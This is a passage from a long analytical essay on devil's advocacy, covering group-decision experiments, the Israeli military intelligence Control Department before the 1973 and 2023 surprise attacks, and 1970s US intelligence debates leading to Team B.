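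Schulz-Hardt and colleagues then asked whether disagreement leads to correct decisions, and whether it helps even when the dissenter is wrong. Groups of three students had to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. Candidate C was the best when all the information was considered, with seven strengths and three weaknesses, while each of the others had four strengths and six weaknesses. But each student received only part of the information, in which C had three strengths and three weaknesses and each rival had four strengths and two weaknesses. In this setup, which psychologists call a hidden profile, a group could find the right candidate only by pooling what its members knew.

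The analysis covered 135 groups. All 19 groups in which every member had the full information chose C. The results for the rest depended on what the members preferred before they met:

| Members' preferences before the discussion | Groups | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 28 | 2 (7%) |
| Disagreed, and all were wrong | 46 | 12 (26%) |
| Disagreed, and one was right | 42 | 26 (62%) |

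Groups with disagreement talked for about 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 minutes for like-minded groups, and mentioned 71 per cent of the available information instead of 54 per cent. They also talked more about candidate C, and this difference statistically accounted for their better decisions. It made no difference whether one member disagreed with the other two or all three preferred different candidates. In one like-minded group, the members told each other whom they preferred and chose that candidate without mentioning any facts, although the instructions had said that each member held unique information and that one candidate was clearly the best.

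The middle row matters most for devil's advocacy, because an appointed critic may not have the right answer. The gain from disagreement among people who were all wrong was 19 percentage points, but the study had so few groups that the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 3 to 35 points. If one more of the like-minded groups had chosen C, the difference would not have been statistically significant. An earlier hidden-profile experiment by Garold Stasser and William Titus (1985) found no benefit from disagreement. Only 12 per cent of the groups with conflicting information found the answer, compared with 24 per cent of those whose information all pointed to the same wrong option.

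The much larger gain from having one member who was right is less surprising, and part of it may have come from those members being better judges to begin with. The researchers could not randomly assign people to prefer C, so they had to use the few who chose it from incomplete information.

Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, studied a different failing, the tendency to stick with a losing course of action or put more into it. Three-person groups repeatedly divided money between two alternatives. The researchers again varied whether the members privately disagreed and whether one of them played devil's advocate. Escalation fell in groups that had both private disagreement and an advocate. This suggests that an advocate can help people use the disagreement they already have, while an advocate in a like-minded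 group may have little disagreement to use. It is less clear that the groups were right to hold back, because cutting losses is sometimes a mistake. The researchers discuss whether the behaviour was rational.

### Why the two sets of results differ

The experiments compare the devil's advocate with different things and measure different outcomes.

| Study | What the advocate was compared with | What the researchers measured | Result for the advocate |
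|---|---|---|---|
| Schweiger and colleagues | Consensus discussion | Quality of strategic decisions | Better |
| Valacich and Schwenk | Expert advice and dialectical inquiry | Alternatives considered, quality of the recommendation | Better |
| *Uncovering hidden profiles* | Free discussion | Decision quality | Better, with more friction |
| Nemeth and colleagues | An authentic dissenter with the same script | Solutions that individuals wrote | Worse |
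| *Productive conflict in group decision making* | Real disagreement within the group | Bias in the search for information | Worse |

Most of the conflict between these experiments comes from their different comparisons. The management experiments mostly suggest that groups with an assigned devil's advocate are more likely to decide correctly than groups that nobody challenges. The social psychologists' experiments suggest that an authentic dissenter improves a group's chance of a correct decision more than an assigned advocate does. These findings can both be true. There is much less evidence in these results that devil's advocates are useless or harmful, which would mean that groups with an assigned advocate do no better than unchallenged groups.

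There is still disagreement about why *A* is positive. In some management experiments, nobody in the room played the devil's advocate. In *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses*, participants received an expert's proposal, a devil's advocate treatment or a dialectical one, either in writing or on videotape, and a control group received no such aid. A written critique may help people write a better strategy because they learn something from it, whether or not anyone believes the objections. Nemeth kept the arguments identical, so her experiments exclude this benefit and isolate the effect of sincerity.

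The experiments also measure different outcomes, and improving one may not improve another. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues ask whether more creative solutions are necessarily better, and point out that reading a different opinion on paper or a screen may differ from discussing it in a group. Nemeth's compensation case has no correct answer, so a participant who considered both sides was thinking in a more balanced way but may not have reached a better award.

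Longer discussion could also explain some of the results. If people decide better because they talk longer and mention more facts, a chair might achieve part of the effect by delaying the vote for half an hour. A good test would give groups without an advocate the same time and written steps as groups with one.

### Students with one task and officials with careers

Fjermestad notes that the experimental groups consist mostly of students, while the case and field studies involve practising managers. Inexperience alone is probably not a serious problem. Schweiger and colleagues' managers benefited from the conflict methods much as students had, and real disagreement affected the German employees and managers as research on students would suggest. But nothing in these participants' careers depended on the outcome, and the same was true of the students.

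In the pilot experiment, each student received nine euros, and those in successful groups had a chance of winning a voucher for a music CD. The groups had no chair and had to agree unanimously, so every dissenter had a veto. An official who disagrees with a minister has no veto and will still work for the minister the next day. According to the National Academies, the main model for laboratory research on group decisions has been the jury, which is an unorganised group. Fjermestad likewise finds that leadership plays a part in the case and field studies but is missing from the experiments.

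These differences could lead laboratory experiments to overstate how well devil's advocates work. In an office, an advocate whose promotion depends on the chair may choose safe objections, and colleagues may hold difficult ones against the person who made them. Members who accept a decision less readily, as the managers in Schweiger and colleagues' study did, can also do more damage in a ministry that has to carry it out than in a laboratory group that doesn't.

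But the experiments may also understate the value of an assigned advocate, because the researchers ensure that someone dissents. Nemeth's accomplice followed a script and risked nothing by disagreeing, whereas the real dissenters in the Bay of Pigs meetings mostly kept quiet. If a real dissenter speaks up with probability *q* and produces a gain of *D* by doing so, waiting for one has an expected gain of *qD*. Appointing an advocate, who produces a gain of *A*, is better whenever *A*/*D* is greater than *q*. An advocate half as effective as a real dissenter would therefore be worth appointing in an organisation where real dissenters stay silent more than half the time.

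This assumes that appointing a devil's advocate leaves *q* unchanged. The appointment might raise *q* by making others feel free to speak, or lower it if they decide that objecting is now the advocate's job. None of the experiments described here measured this effect, although it is probably what a government department most needs to know.

The 2001 results suggest that if a member is known to have doubts, the leader should ask for that person's honest opinion and avoid calling it devil's advocacy, since the label removed the benefit even when everyone knew the advocate was sincere. President Johnson's nickname for Bill Moyers probably had a similar effect. Nemeth told Schlitz that when nobody has doubts, the closest substitute is a serious written case against the decision. Her evidence is the practice of an investment firm, Finchwood Capital, rather than an experiment. After choosing a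 stock, people there spend several days writing pages on why the choice is wrong and then answer questions about them.

Recent research has not settled these questions. Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of Nemeth's experiments. *Who Plays Devil's Advocate?* (2026) describes four studies with 1,481 people that developed a 26-item questionnaire to measure who tends to take the role. McIntyre, Hales and Moon, who wrote it, assume that devil's advocacy improves group decisions and note that little is known about when and why people do it. Other recent experiments assign the role to a language model.

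In the course notes *Improving deliberation*, Collins calls the research on devil's advocates mixed and says less of it has been done in organisations than in laboratories. Fjermestad's case and field studies favour dialectical inquiry, whereas the experiments favour devil's advocacy. A company that tries a method once, with its own executives, usually has no second company to compare itself with, so these cases cannot show which method works better, but they do involve people who have to live with their decisions. The longest record of that kind for devil's advocacy comes from the unit that Israeli military intelligence set up after 1973.

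## Israel's devil's advocate unit since 1973

On 6 October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on Yom Kippur, one of the holiest Jewish holy days. Israel had not called up its reserves in time, and more than 2,600 of its soldiers died in the 19 days of fighting. The army had counted on its intelligence directorate to warn of such an attack, but the directorate rated war improbable even though it saw the preparations on both fronts.

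Its assessment, which Israelis later called "the conception", was that Egypt would not start a war until it could offset the superiority of the Israeli Air Force and strike targets deep inside Israel. For that it needed advanced strike aircraft or surface-to-surface missiles from the Soviet bloc, which it had not yet received. Syria would not fight without Egypt. Good sources supported these premises, and the conception had seemed to prove right several times. But in 1972 President Anwar Sadat of Egypt changed his strategy. He decided to seize a limited part of the Sinai Peninsula under the protection of the air defences he already had, hoping to start negotiations over the rest. He could do this without the missing weapons. A key assumptions check is meant to catch premises like this one that were once true but no longer are.

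Analysts interpreted each warning to fit the conception. King Hussein of Jordan had warned Prime Minister Golda Meir weeks before the war. Intercepted messages showed the families of Soviet advisers leaving Syria, and Egyptian soldiers had permission to break the Ramadan fast. Lieutenant Binyamin Siman-Tov, a junior intelligence officer in the army's Southern Command, judged that Egypt was preparing to attack, but the command's intelligence chief, David Gedaliah, disregarded him. Intelligence officers in the navy and in Northern Command also thought war was coming. None of these assessments reached the leaders of military intelligence.

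Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, later testified that the listening devices Israel had planted inside Egypt were his insurance in case his analysts were wrong. Several scholars and former officers say he refused to switch them on earlier because he thought an attack unlikely and didn't want to put the devices at risk. Zeira denies this. If they are right, he relied on the conception in deciding whether to run the test that could have disproved it.

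After the war, the Agranat Commission, a state inquiry, found that the dominance of military intelligence was a primary cause of the failure. *Who Should Provide Israel with Strategic Warning?* (Roll, 2025) lists four structural changes the commission recommended. The prime minister should have an intelligence adviser from outside the army, the foreign ministry a stronger research unit, and the Mossad (the foreign intelligence service) its own analysts, while military intelligence should keep to military questions. The commission also wanted a mechanism for critical thinking inside military intelligence.

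Most of the structural changes did not last. Zvi Zamir, who headed the Mossad in 1973, blamed resistance from military intelligence and rivalry among ministers who did not want the prime minister to gain so much power over intelligence. An internal critic was easier to accept because military intelligence could appoint one and remain the country's main source of strategic assessments.

### How the Control Department works

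Shlomo Gazit, Zeira's successor, set up the Control Department. Its nickname, Ipcha Mistabra, is an Aramaic phrase from the Talmud meaning "on the contrary". The department challenges assessments by the research division, military intelligence's main body of analysts. The fullest account is a Hebrew history by Sternberg, Siman-Tov and Matza (2023), *The Devil's Advocate*, which draws on internal documents. The three historians dislike the department's official name. They think it sounds mechanical, and because it shares a root with the Hebrew word for "criticism", it makes people think of pedantry and hindsight.

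Since the mid-1980s the head of the department has reported directly to the head of military intelligence, so he can bypass the head of the research division, whose work he criticises. He can also send papers outside the directorate, and by his own account he sent two to decision-makers throughout the army and the government in September 2023. The published descriptions include no requirement that anyone reply.

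The department has always been small compared with the organisation it checks. On 7 October 2023 it had two officers, who could examine only the research division's assessments, according to an Army Radio report relayed in All Israel News' *IDF implements radical changes in its intelligence branch after Oct 7 failures*. Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog's *Devil's Advocacy and Cyber Security* points out that a devil's advocate also needs unrestricted access to source material, but there is now so much material that access alone could overwhelm a small office. Kobi Michael's review of the history, INSS's *Intelligence Supervision* (2024), quotes the historians' warning that the department is falling further behind the analysts in staff, specialist knowledge and technical skill. An analyst can then dismiss a critique by pointing to a report the critic hasn't read or a meeting he didn't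 attend.

Tamir Hayman, who headed military intelligence from 2018 to 2021, decided to make the department a civilian body, according to INSS. The change may have been partial or later reversed, because Army Radio counted officers there in 2023 and the press describes the department's head at the time as an officer.

The historians distinguish four ways of challenging an assessment: devil's advocacy, a "shadow" approach, alternative thinking and peer review. All four are hard to apply because research papers often mix several arguments or don't make clear how firmly the analysts hold them, so the critic must first work out what the claim is.

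The critic also has to keep working with the people he criticises. The historians write that the department's purpose is to "shock, upset, shake, and destabilize". If its head does this too often, analysts may leave him out of the discussions where they form their views, and he can then no longer respond to events as they happen. They are less likely to take criticism personally if he discusses his objections with them before writing. The historians recommend a balance between confrontation and dialogue, but they also think the department is most effective when the head of military intelligence trusts its leader, which makes it depend heavily on the person whose organisation it is supposed to challenge.

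Limited attempts to copy the arrangement in the Mossad and in the Shin Bet, the domestic security service, failed, as did efforts to create a joint body for all the agencies. These failures mattered in Gaza, where military intelligence shared responsibility for analysis with the Shin Bet. Israel has a separate channel for individual dissent, the "different opinion" document, which is supposed to carry disagreement from analysts of any rank to senior levels.

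### The "tenth man" rule

Many people know the Israeli approach as the "tenth man" rule. In the film *World War Z*, a Mossad official explains that if nine advisers dismiss a danger, the tenth must assume they are wrong and investigate it. Sternberg and colleagues retell the scene as popular culture, and there is no sign that the rule was ever doctrine. The real department is a permanent office within one agency, not a committee of ten, and it does not wait for a unanimous vote.

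The historians compare the scene to advice from the American investor John Templeton. He said that people should follow ten engineers who agree on how to build a bridge, or ten doctors who agree on a diagnosis, but should avoid a share that ten analysts call cheap. The historians suggest that intelligence is more like investing than like the world of the film.

Agreement among analysts about an adversary deserves more suspicion than agreement among engineers about a bridge, because an adversary who knows what Israel believes about him can act to confirm it. Hamas, the Islamist group that ruled Gaza, reportedly said on channels it assumed Israel was monitoring that it wanted to avoid another war. Even so, unanimous analysts are often right, and a rule that always treated them as wrong would produce many false alarms.

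### Four cases before 2023

Four former senior officers of the department each discuss one case in the history: Israel's withdrawal from Lebanon in 2000, a Hezbollah missile attack in 2006, the discovery of a Syrian nuclear reactor, and the Arab Spring.

The clearest example of the department being right comes from the 2006 war with Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, when a C-802 missile hit an Israeli naval vessel off the Lebanese coast and killed four people. The crew had not activated the ship's anti-missile system because naval intelligence denied that Hezbollah had such a weapon. According to the Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog, the devil's advocate had argued that reports showed Hezbollah did have Iranian missiles of this kind. The blog does not date the argument, so it is unclear how much time the navy had to act on it.

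The department reached the correct judgment, but the ship still sailed with its defence switched off. This is evidence against the same blog's claim that the department "made an impact" in this case. Naval intelligence was wrong in 2006, though in 1973 it had been right when the central research department was wrong. A critic who looks only at the central analysts can therefore miss a mistake made in another unit.

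The other three cases are less useful for scoring the department, because INSS reports their subjects but not the positions it took. They do show how varied its work has been:

- Israel withdrew its forces from southern Lebanon in May 2000 without an agreement. To assess that decision, the department had to consider what an Israeli action would lead to, as well as what the enemy intended. Some commanders wanted it to criticise the army's own plans more generally, but its work eventually narrowed to the products, procedures and structure of military intelligence.
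- The Syrian reactor was a secret that someone had to discover. Israel bombed it in September 2007. Here a critic could ask whether scattered signs fitted a project that most analysts thought unlikely.
- The Arab Spring, the wave of uprisings that began in Tunisia in December 2010, was not the result of an enemy plan, so there was no decision for intelligence to uncover. A devil's advocate could have argued every year that a government was about to fall, and would have been wrong almost every time.

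The department also failed to prevent errors of excessive suspicion. When Sadat flew to Israel in 1977 to start peace talks, military intelligence still thought the visit might be part of a deception. Many officers had learned from 1973 to fear a surprise attack, which did little to help them recognise an offer of peace.

### The weeks before 7 October 2023

On 7 October 2023, Hamas fighters broke through the barrier around Gaza. They and others who followed them killed nearly 1,200 people and abducted 251. Israeli intelligence had again relied on a comfortable assessment, which was that Hamas valued its rule over Gaza, feared Israeli retaliation and wanted quiet.

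The head of the Control Department had challenged this assessment, according to a Channel 12 television report summarised in The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*. The report quotes a letter that the unnamed officer wrote on 3 December 2023. He listed four occasions:

| Date in 2023 | What he did | Who received it |
|---|---|---|
| 21 September | Sent a written note | Decision-makers in the army and government |
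| 26 September | Sent a second written note | Decision-makers in the army and government |
| 26 September | Gave a speech | The annual strategic assessment session of military intelligence |
| 27 September | Argued his case in a weekly debate | The head of military intelligence |

His central claim was that Hamas would soon start a confrontation with Israel. He thought Hamas felt threatened by progress towards normal relations between Israel and Saudi Arabia, and by signs that the Palestinian Authority, its rival in the West Bank, was recovering. He was right that Hamas's intentions had changed and that the danger was near.

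But the reported warnings included no date, place, method or scale. Israel had fought several limited rounds with armed groups in Gaza, most recently in May 2023, and readers could easily have taken "confrontation" to mean another one. A general who fully believed the warnings might still have prepared for rockets without reinforcing the fence.

The quotations also come from the December letter, not the September notes, so they reflect how the officer summarised his argument after the attack. His statement that the notes were "widely distributed" among decision-makers is evidence that he sent them, but does not show who read them.

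Others in the army had the missing information about how Hamas might attack. Since 2018 the army had received reports of a Hamas plan for a large-scale invasion, which it called "Jericho's Walls" and dismissed as unrealistic. In July 2023 a non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, warned that a Hamas exercise closely matched the plan. Her superiors called the scenario imaginary, but in late September or early October she wrote to senior intelligence officers that the plan was no longer "only on paper", in an e-mail quoted by IDA, an American defence research institute.

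The Control Department's argument was about Hamas's intentions, and hers was about its capabilities. Together they would have made a much stronger warning than either did alone. It isn't known whether the department's two officers had seen her work. Their authority covered only the research division, so it wasn't their job to check how Unit 8200 or the army's Gaza Division handled such reports.

Even the head of the research division, Brigadier General Amit Saar, may have had doubts. The Jerusalem Post's *Could October 7 have been prevented?* reports that he later told Israeli television he had drafted an urgent warning to the prime minister and security cabinet, to send after the Simchat Torah holiday on 7 October. This is again an official's own account after a disaster. If it is accurate, the department was no longer alone in expecting trouble, and general warnings were more common than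 specific reasons to reinforce the Gaza border that weekend.

The leaders had other reasons not to act. According to The Cipher Brief's opinion article *One Year Later, Lessons from Israel's October 7 Intelligence Failures*, confidence about Gaza had led Israel to move troops and intelligence resources elsewhere. Unit 8200 stopped collecting on Gaza at night and on weekends and no longer intercepted Hamas's tactical communications. In May 2023 the intelligence officer of Southern Command complained that Israel was collecting too little intelligence on Gaza, but nobody corrected this. The belief that Hamas wanted quiet thus reduced the evidence that could have disproved it, as Zeira's belief had in 1973.

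According to some reports, Hamas first planned its attack for the eve of Passover that spring and called it off when it noticed changes in the Israeli army's deployment. The army seems to have concluded that the warning behind those changes was wrong. A warning that prevents an attack looks the same afterwards as a false alarm, so an accurate analyst may lose credibility.

### What the army's inquiries found

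The evidence for the four warnings comes from the officer's letter and press reports. The army's published inquiries are separate evidence. Summaries of them by Roll and by The Times of Israel's military correspondent do not mention the Control Department's notes, but they support the officer's description of the assessment he was attacking.

In February 2025 the army published parts of its internal review. As Roll summarises it, military intelligence believed that Israel had deterred Hamas and that its leader, Yahya Sinwar, wanted quiet. Because of these assumptions, officers misread signs of an attack. They had contrary information, even in the last few hours before the attack, but did not use it to challenge the assumptions.

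A committee of former senior officers under Sami Turgeman, a retired general, then reviewed the army's inquiries. In November 2025 it found that many were inadequate and that some subjects had not been investigated, most importantly the handling of the "Jericho's Walls" reports, according to Fabian's *Ex-general to lead probe into IDF's handling of intel on Hamas attack*. The committee wrote that units had held "high-quality and exceptional intelligence" and called the failure "long-standing, systemic, and organisational", as quoted by TRT World. Eyal Zamir, the army's chief of staff, appointed another retired general, Roni Numa, to lead an investigation into the handling of the reports. He gave Numa's team two months and did not authorise it to recommend action against individual officers.

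Zamir called for a broader, external investigation, but Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's government rejected a state commission of the kind that examined the 1973 war, so the army has mostly investigated itself. The importance of the Control Department's notes depends largely on what ministers read in September 2023 and why they did not respond, which an army committee cannot easily establish.

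### What has changed since

The only reported reform of the department itself dates from early 2025. All Israel News relayed an Army Radio report that military intelligence was expanding the department significantly, extending its authority from the research division to every unit in the directorate, and promoting its head to brigadier general, the same rank as the directorate's other senior officers. If military intelligence has carried this out, the department can now examine gaps like the one between its own warning and the one in Unit 8200. The higher rank may also help its head get into meetings, but neither the wider authority nor the promotion requires anyone to answer him.

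Military intelligence also plans reforms across the whole directorate. It intends to teach more Arabic and Islam, strengthen its network of human sources and revive its unit for public sources. Fabian reports in *At conference 3 years on from Oct. 7, IDF chief says military learning from disaster* that Zamir gave the Unit 8200 officer a certificate of appreciation at a conference on the lessons of the attack, and told commanders not to allow "a culture of pleasing". In July 2026, Ynetnews described constant questioning and respect for junior dissenters as stated aims, and reported that fewer recruits were volunteering for military intelligence. It will be hard to tell whether the culture has changed until a junior officer next voices an unwelcome view.

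The army has also decided to rely less on judging what its enemies want. It now defines warning as the core mission of military intelligence, but it intends to prepare for what enemies are capable of, so that it is ready for a surprise war "even when deterrence and warnings fail". Several senior officers also wanted to concentrate on capabilities after 1973, but the idea met objections over its cost. Amos Yadlin, a former head of military intelligence, argued in 2013 that if Israel stopped assessing intentions it would have to remain on constant alert. As long as the army can afford to prepare for the worst, it will depend less on whether anyone listens to the Control Department.

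### Why the warnings had no effect

Three explanations fit at least some of this evidence: the department failed, its audience failed, or people had stopped taking its dissent seriously because dissent was its job.

One criticism of the department is that it acted too late. All four reported warnings came ten to sixteen days before the attack, although the mistaken view of Hamas was years old. A unit meant to challenge such views should have started much earlier, and the press reports describe no earlier challenge on Gaza. Uri Bar-Joseph, a historian of the 1973 failure, concludes in *Between Two Failures* that the mechanisms for control and doubt failed in 2023 as they had in 1973. But it is difficult to put much of the blame on two officers, since others had decided how small the department would be.

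The department also worked with material that others had collected. Bar-Joseph thinks the 2023 failure was largely a failure of collection, despite Israel's wide access to information. But Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of the research division, argues in *The "Perfect Storm"* that Israel had the information and could not judge its meaning, because a false conception had become established among intelligence officers and politicians. The Turgeman committee's finding supports Kuperwasser's view. If he is right, a devil's advocate with full access could have built a strong case from reports that Israel already had.

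There is more evidence that the unit's readers failed. The notes reportedly went to people who could have acted on them, and The Cipher Brief says that senior officials ignored both notes. The political scientist Stein (2024) argues in *Bringing Politics Back In* that most explanations of the surprise neglect civilian leaders' worldviews and priorities. Roll likewise says that the mistaken view of Hamas came to a considerable extent from politicians. It suited their policy, because as long as Hamas ruled Gaza they could argue that there was little point in negotiating with any Palestinian leadership. If so, a critic inside military intelligence was challenging the government's strategy as well as an analyst's opinion.

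Earlier reforms may have made this harder. *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (Kuperwasser, 2007) describes how military intelligence moved closer to decision-makers and began to offer policy recommendations. Kuperwasser recognised that it also needed some distance to remain objective. Closeness makes leaders more likely to read an intelligence paper, but it also makes analysts and leaders more likely to share the same mistake.

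It is not obvious what a minister should do on being told that Hamas will attack "soon", since Israel could not keep its reserves mobilised indefinitely. Short of mobilisation, the head of military intelligence could have moved intelligence collection back to Gaza for a month, or asked every unit to send in whatever it had on Hamas's plans for an attack. That request would probably have turned up "Jericho's Walls", but no report describes anyone making it.

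The remaining explanation is that a permanent critic's disagreement becomes routine. A devil's advocate attacks views that are usually correct, so he is usually wrong, and readers learn to discount him. In an abstract reproduced in Red Teams' *The Devil's Advocate in Intelligence*, Eyal Pascovich, who studied the Israeli department, notes that such an advocate sometimes presents the opposing view artificially.

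Bayes' rule shows how much a reader can learn from the mere fact that the advocate disagrees. Let *w* be the probability that the prevailing view is wrong. Let *a* be how often the advocate objects to wrong views and *b* how often he objects to correct ones. After an objection, the odds that the view is wrong are:

*w*/(1 − *w*) × *a*/*b*

An advocate who must object to everything is as likely to object to a correct view as to a wrong one, so his objection alone doesn't change the odds that the view is wrong. The reader can learn something only by studying the argument. Suppose instead that the advocate chooses his subjects, and objects to 60 per cent of wrong views but only 10 per cent of correct ones. If the reader thought there was a 5 per cent chance that a view was wrong, an objection should raise that to 24 per cent, even before the reader studies the paper. The reader can make this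 adjustment only if he knows the advocate's record.

The head of the department seems to have meant what he wrote in September 2023, and he seems to have thought the matter urgent, since he intervened four times in a week. But his readers may have taken it as just another paper from the office that always disagrees. As in Nemeth's experiments, his sincerity may not have outweighed his assigned role. A department could reduce this problem by giving a confidence level for each paper and showing readers its past record, so that they could distinguish real warnings from exercises.

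But routine cannot be the main explanation, because dissent that was not routine failed too. The Unit 8200 officer had not been assigned to dissent. She had studied the exercise herself, believed what she wrote and offered specific evidence, and her superiors still dismissed her. The same had happened to Siman-Tov in 1973, before the department existed. A better devil's advocate cannot fix this problem when superiors reject sincere critics as well as assigned ones. Sarit Shapira, a reserve officer who examines the culture of military intelligence in *The Missing Voice*, warns against silencing unusual opinions and showing aggression towards the people who hold them.

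The evidence therefore suggests that the warning went unheeded mostly because of the people who received it, though the department's size and narrow remit also weakened it. This conclusion could change if a later inquiry finds that the September notes reached fewer people than the officer believed.

### Judging the department by the competition it creates

Sternberg and colleagues, who finished their history before the 2023 attack, argue against judging the department by how often it was right or wrong. In their view, as INSS quotes it, the department succeeds if it "encourages competition over the interpretation", which forces the analysts to sharpen their arguments and state their assumptions. They also argue that a culture of control requires an institution of control, because people naturally defend their own ideas and rarely find their own blind spots.

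This is a fairer standard than counting correct predictions, because a mistaken challenge can still improve an accurate assessment. The Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog finds such benefits in Israel, where analysts know they will have to defend their work, but reports that groupthink and clashing egos persist.

The standard is weak, however, because almost any disagreement can count as competition, so the department could claim success even if no assessment changed. The standard should also require a visible response, such as a written reply from the research division, a change in the wording of an assessment or a new request for information. None of the reports about September 2023 mention such a response, so by the historians' own standard the department had little success at that critical time.

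The unit had official approval. Aharon Haliva, then the head of military intelligence, wrote the introduction to the history and gave its authors an award for creative thinking. By the officer's account, Haliva heard the fourth warning on 27 September. He resigned in 2024.

The Cipher Brief reaches the opposite conclusion to the historians and recommends training all analysts in structured techniques instead of depending on "lone designated contrarians". Asaf Heller, a former intelligence officer, offers some support for this in *The Road to the Intelligence Failure*, where he says that military intelligence paid no systematic attention to assessment methods. But the two proposals can work together, because analysts who write down their premises give a devil's advocate something specific to challenge, and he can also notice premises they all left out.

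Claver and van de Meeberg studied devil's advocacy in Dutch military intelligence from 2008 to 2020 as a form of quality assurance. Much like the Israeli historians, they judged the critic by whether he improved the work, not by whether he predicted the next war. The Israeli history also covers the Netherlands. INSS questions that choice because the country is not an important intelligence power, but that is a weak reason to leave it out. Surprise attacks are rare, and Israel's record includes only two great failures in fifty years. Even a small service produces ordinary reports every week, and a reviewer can compare those before and after a challenge.

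## Competing teams in US intelligence, from the 1974 proposal to Team B

The October 1973 war surprised American as well as Israeli intelligence. Two days before it began, the US agencies judged major fighting unlikely in their joint watch report. On the day of the attack, analysts wrote in a daily bulletin for senior officials that neither side seemed bent on starting a war, and that a military adventure would be "suicidal" for Syria's president. William Colby had been Director of Central Intelligence, running the CIA and coordinating the other agencies, for about a month. That autumn he wrote to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger that the agencies must somehow build in "an automatic challenge or advocacy of variations to the consensus".

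Colby used "automatic" to mean that a challenge would happen whether or not anyone chose to make one. His staff's first recommendations placed the challenger outside the intelligence agencies. According to the covering memo, everyone wanted a challenge mechanism but would disagree over the details, as they later did.

### The devil's advocate proposal of 1974

General Daniel Graham, Colby's deputy for the intelligence community, first tested the role of devil's advocate in January 1974, when one of his staff played it at a meeting of China analysts from across the agencies. By November the staff had tried it three times, once on a paper about Soviet policy towards détente, the easing of tension with the United States. Graham's other idea was to add an annex to estimates that the agencies approved unanimously year after year, containing a contrived dissent labelled as artificial. The label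 would have been honest with readers, but Nemeth's later experiments suggest that such a label makes a dissent less effective.

Meanwhile the Product Review Division, which evaluated finished intelligence, interviewed current and former managers about making the role permanent, as well as the national intelligence officers, who each ran the estimates on one region or subject. The division's November 1974 proposal described a gap that a critic might fill. The Board of National Estimates had questioned every estimate before it went out, with one or more members in effect acting as devil's advocate, but the board no longer existed. Analysts who spent most of their time on daily reporting now wrote the estimates too.

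Most of the people interviewed did not want an official critic and preferred analysts to argue with one another early in the drafting. One said the role drives a person to more and more extreme positions, partly because everybody knows he is acting. Another asked what the agencies should do with an objection they had no reason to accept, apart from asking policymakers to worry about it. Some made an exception for judgments that would have very serious consequences if wrong.

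The division's options included a temporary challenger, a panel of three or four eminent people, and a new office as large as the national intelligence officers' own. It observed that managers generally found the options "least likely to have a real impact" the most acceptable. This is because an effective challenge means delays and rewriting for managers, while the benefit is avoiding a surprise, perhaps years later. Their approval is therefore a poor guide to which option to choose. Their resistance doesn't prove that an option would work either, since they also resist bad ideas, and the division's only evidence came from interviews.

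Richard Shryock, who headed the division, wrote later that month that the challenger's main job was to help analysts. He listed three occupational hazards that analysts face: preconceptions, a consensus that reinforces itself, and absorption in the day's news. He wrote that the challenger should not share the analysts' preconceptions or read every current report, because his value would lie mainly in a different perspective. But, as in Israel, analysts can easily dismiss a critic who has missed a report.

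George Carver, who supervised the national intelligence officers, replied in February 1975 with a memo titled "Devilish Advocacy". He wrote that majorities are sometimes wrong, but that assuming they always are is rash and shows a worrying lack of confidence in the analysts. This is a good argument against a "tenth man" rule, but a weaker one against a routine test, which a manager can order while believing that the majority is probably right. Carver accepted that near-unanimous papers, and papers where an error could be disastrous, needed particular care, but he wanted his own officers to provide it by allowing full debate. Shryock disagreed with him about whether analysts needed an outsider, but he also thought the existing system could accommodate the procedure, so an independent office had little support.

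General Samuel Wilson, Graham's successor, sent Colby a compromise the same month. The national intelligence officers would make sure that minority views got a hearing and would report the main disputes upwards. Carver would normally appoint a devil's advocate only when a paper by several agencies met one of three conditions:

- The paper was unusually significant for US interests and policies.
- It contained judgments that were clearly controversial.
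- It made estimates that, if wrong, would probably have very important and adverse effects on US attitudes and policies.

The advocate would be a senior officer who stayed with the paper throughout its drafting and sought out other dissenters in the agencies. That search was the best part of the plan, because it used a contrived dissenter to find authentic ones. The plan's weakness was how advocates would be appointed. One condition was that the paper be controversial, but controversial papers already have critics, and the reassuring reports of October 1973 were not controversial. The other two conditions could have covered those reports, but only if Carver, who had just argued against the idea, decided to appoint someone. An advocate also could probably have done little about a daily bulletin, which has no long drafting process to follow.

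No known record shows that Colby made a decision. Marchio, who later evaluated analysis for the Director of National Intelligence, thinks the initiatives of the 1970s still have lessons for the agencies. In 1977 the new National Foreign Assessment Center set up a smaller version, the Senior Review Panel. Its three members, who had careers in government, the military and academia, reviewed important papers, acted as devil's advocates and suggested alternative conclusions. In 1982, eight years after Graham's trials, the panel called the record of devil's advocacy mixed but thought the technique could have substantial value, and recommended trying it on one or two subjects. The first lasting unit of this kind, the CIA Red Cell, was set up after the attacks of September 2001.

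### Who asked for Team B, and who chose it

The best-known challenge of the decade began in August 1975, when the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, an outside panel whose members included the physicist Edward Teller, asked President Ford for a "competitive analysis" of the estimates of Soviet nuclear forces. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978), the board made the request because it already believed the estimates understated Soviet progress.

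Colby, with the unanimous support of the agency heads, put the board off by inviting it to examine the next estimate first. Three of its members did so, found weaknesses and asked again in April 1976. By then George H. W. Bush had replaced Colby, and he agreed. *It's Time to Bench 'Team B'*, a Los Angeles Times opinion article, claims that he gave in to pressure from Ford, who faced a right-wing challenger in the Republican primaries, and from the Pentagon, which wanted to undermine détente. Source notes in *Intelligence and the Experiment in Competitive Analysis*, from the State Department's Office of the Historian, show Bush and Carver being more cooperative. Carver drafted the ground rules for the board to sign, although he disliked devil's advocates, and Bush approved the draft with the words "let her fly!!".

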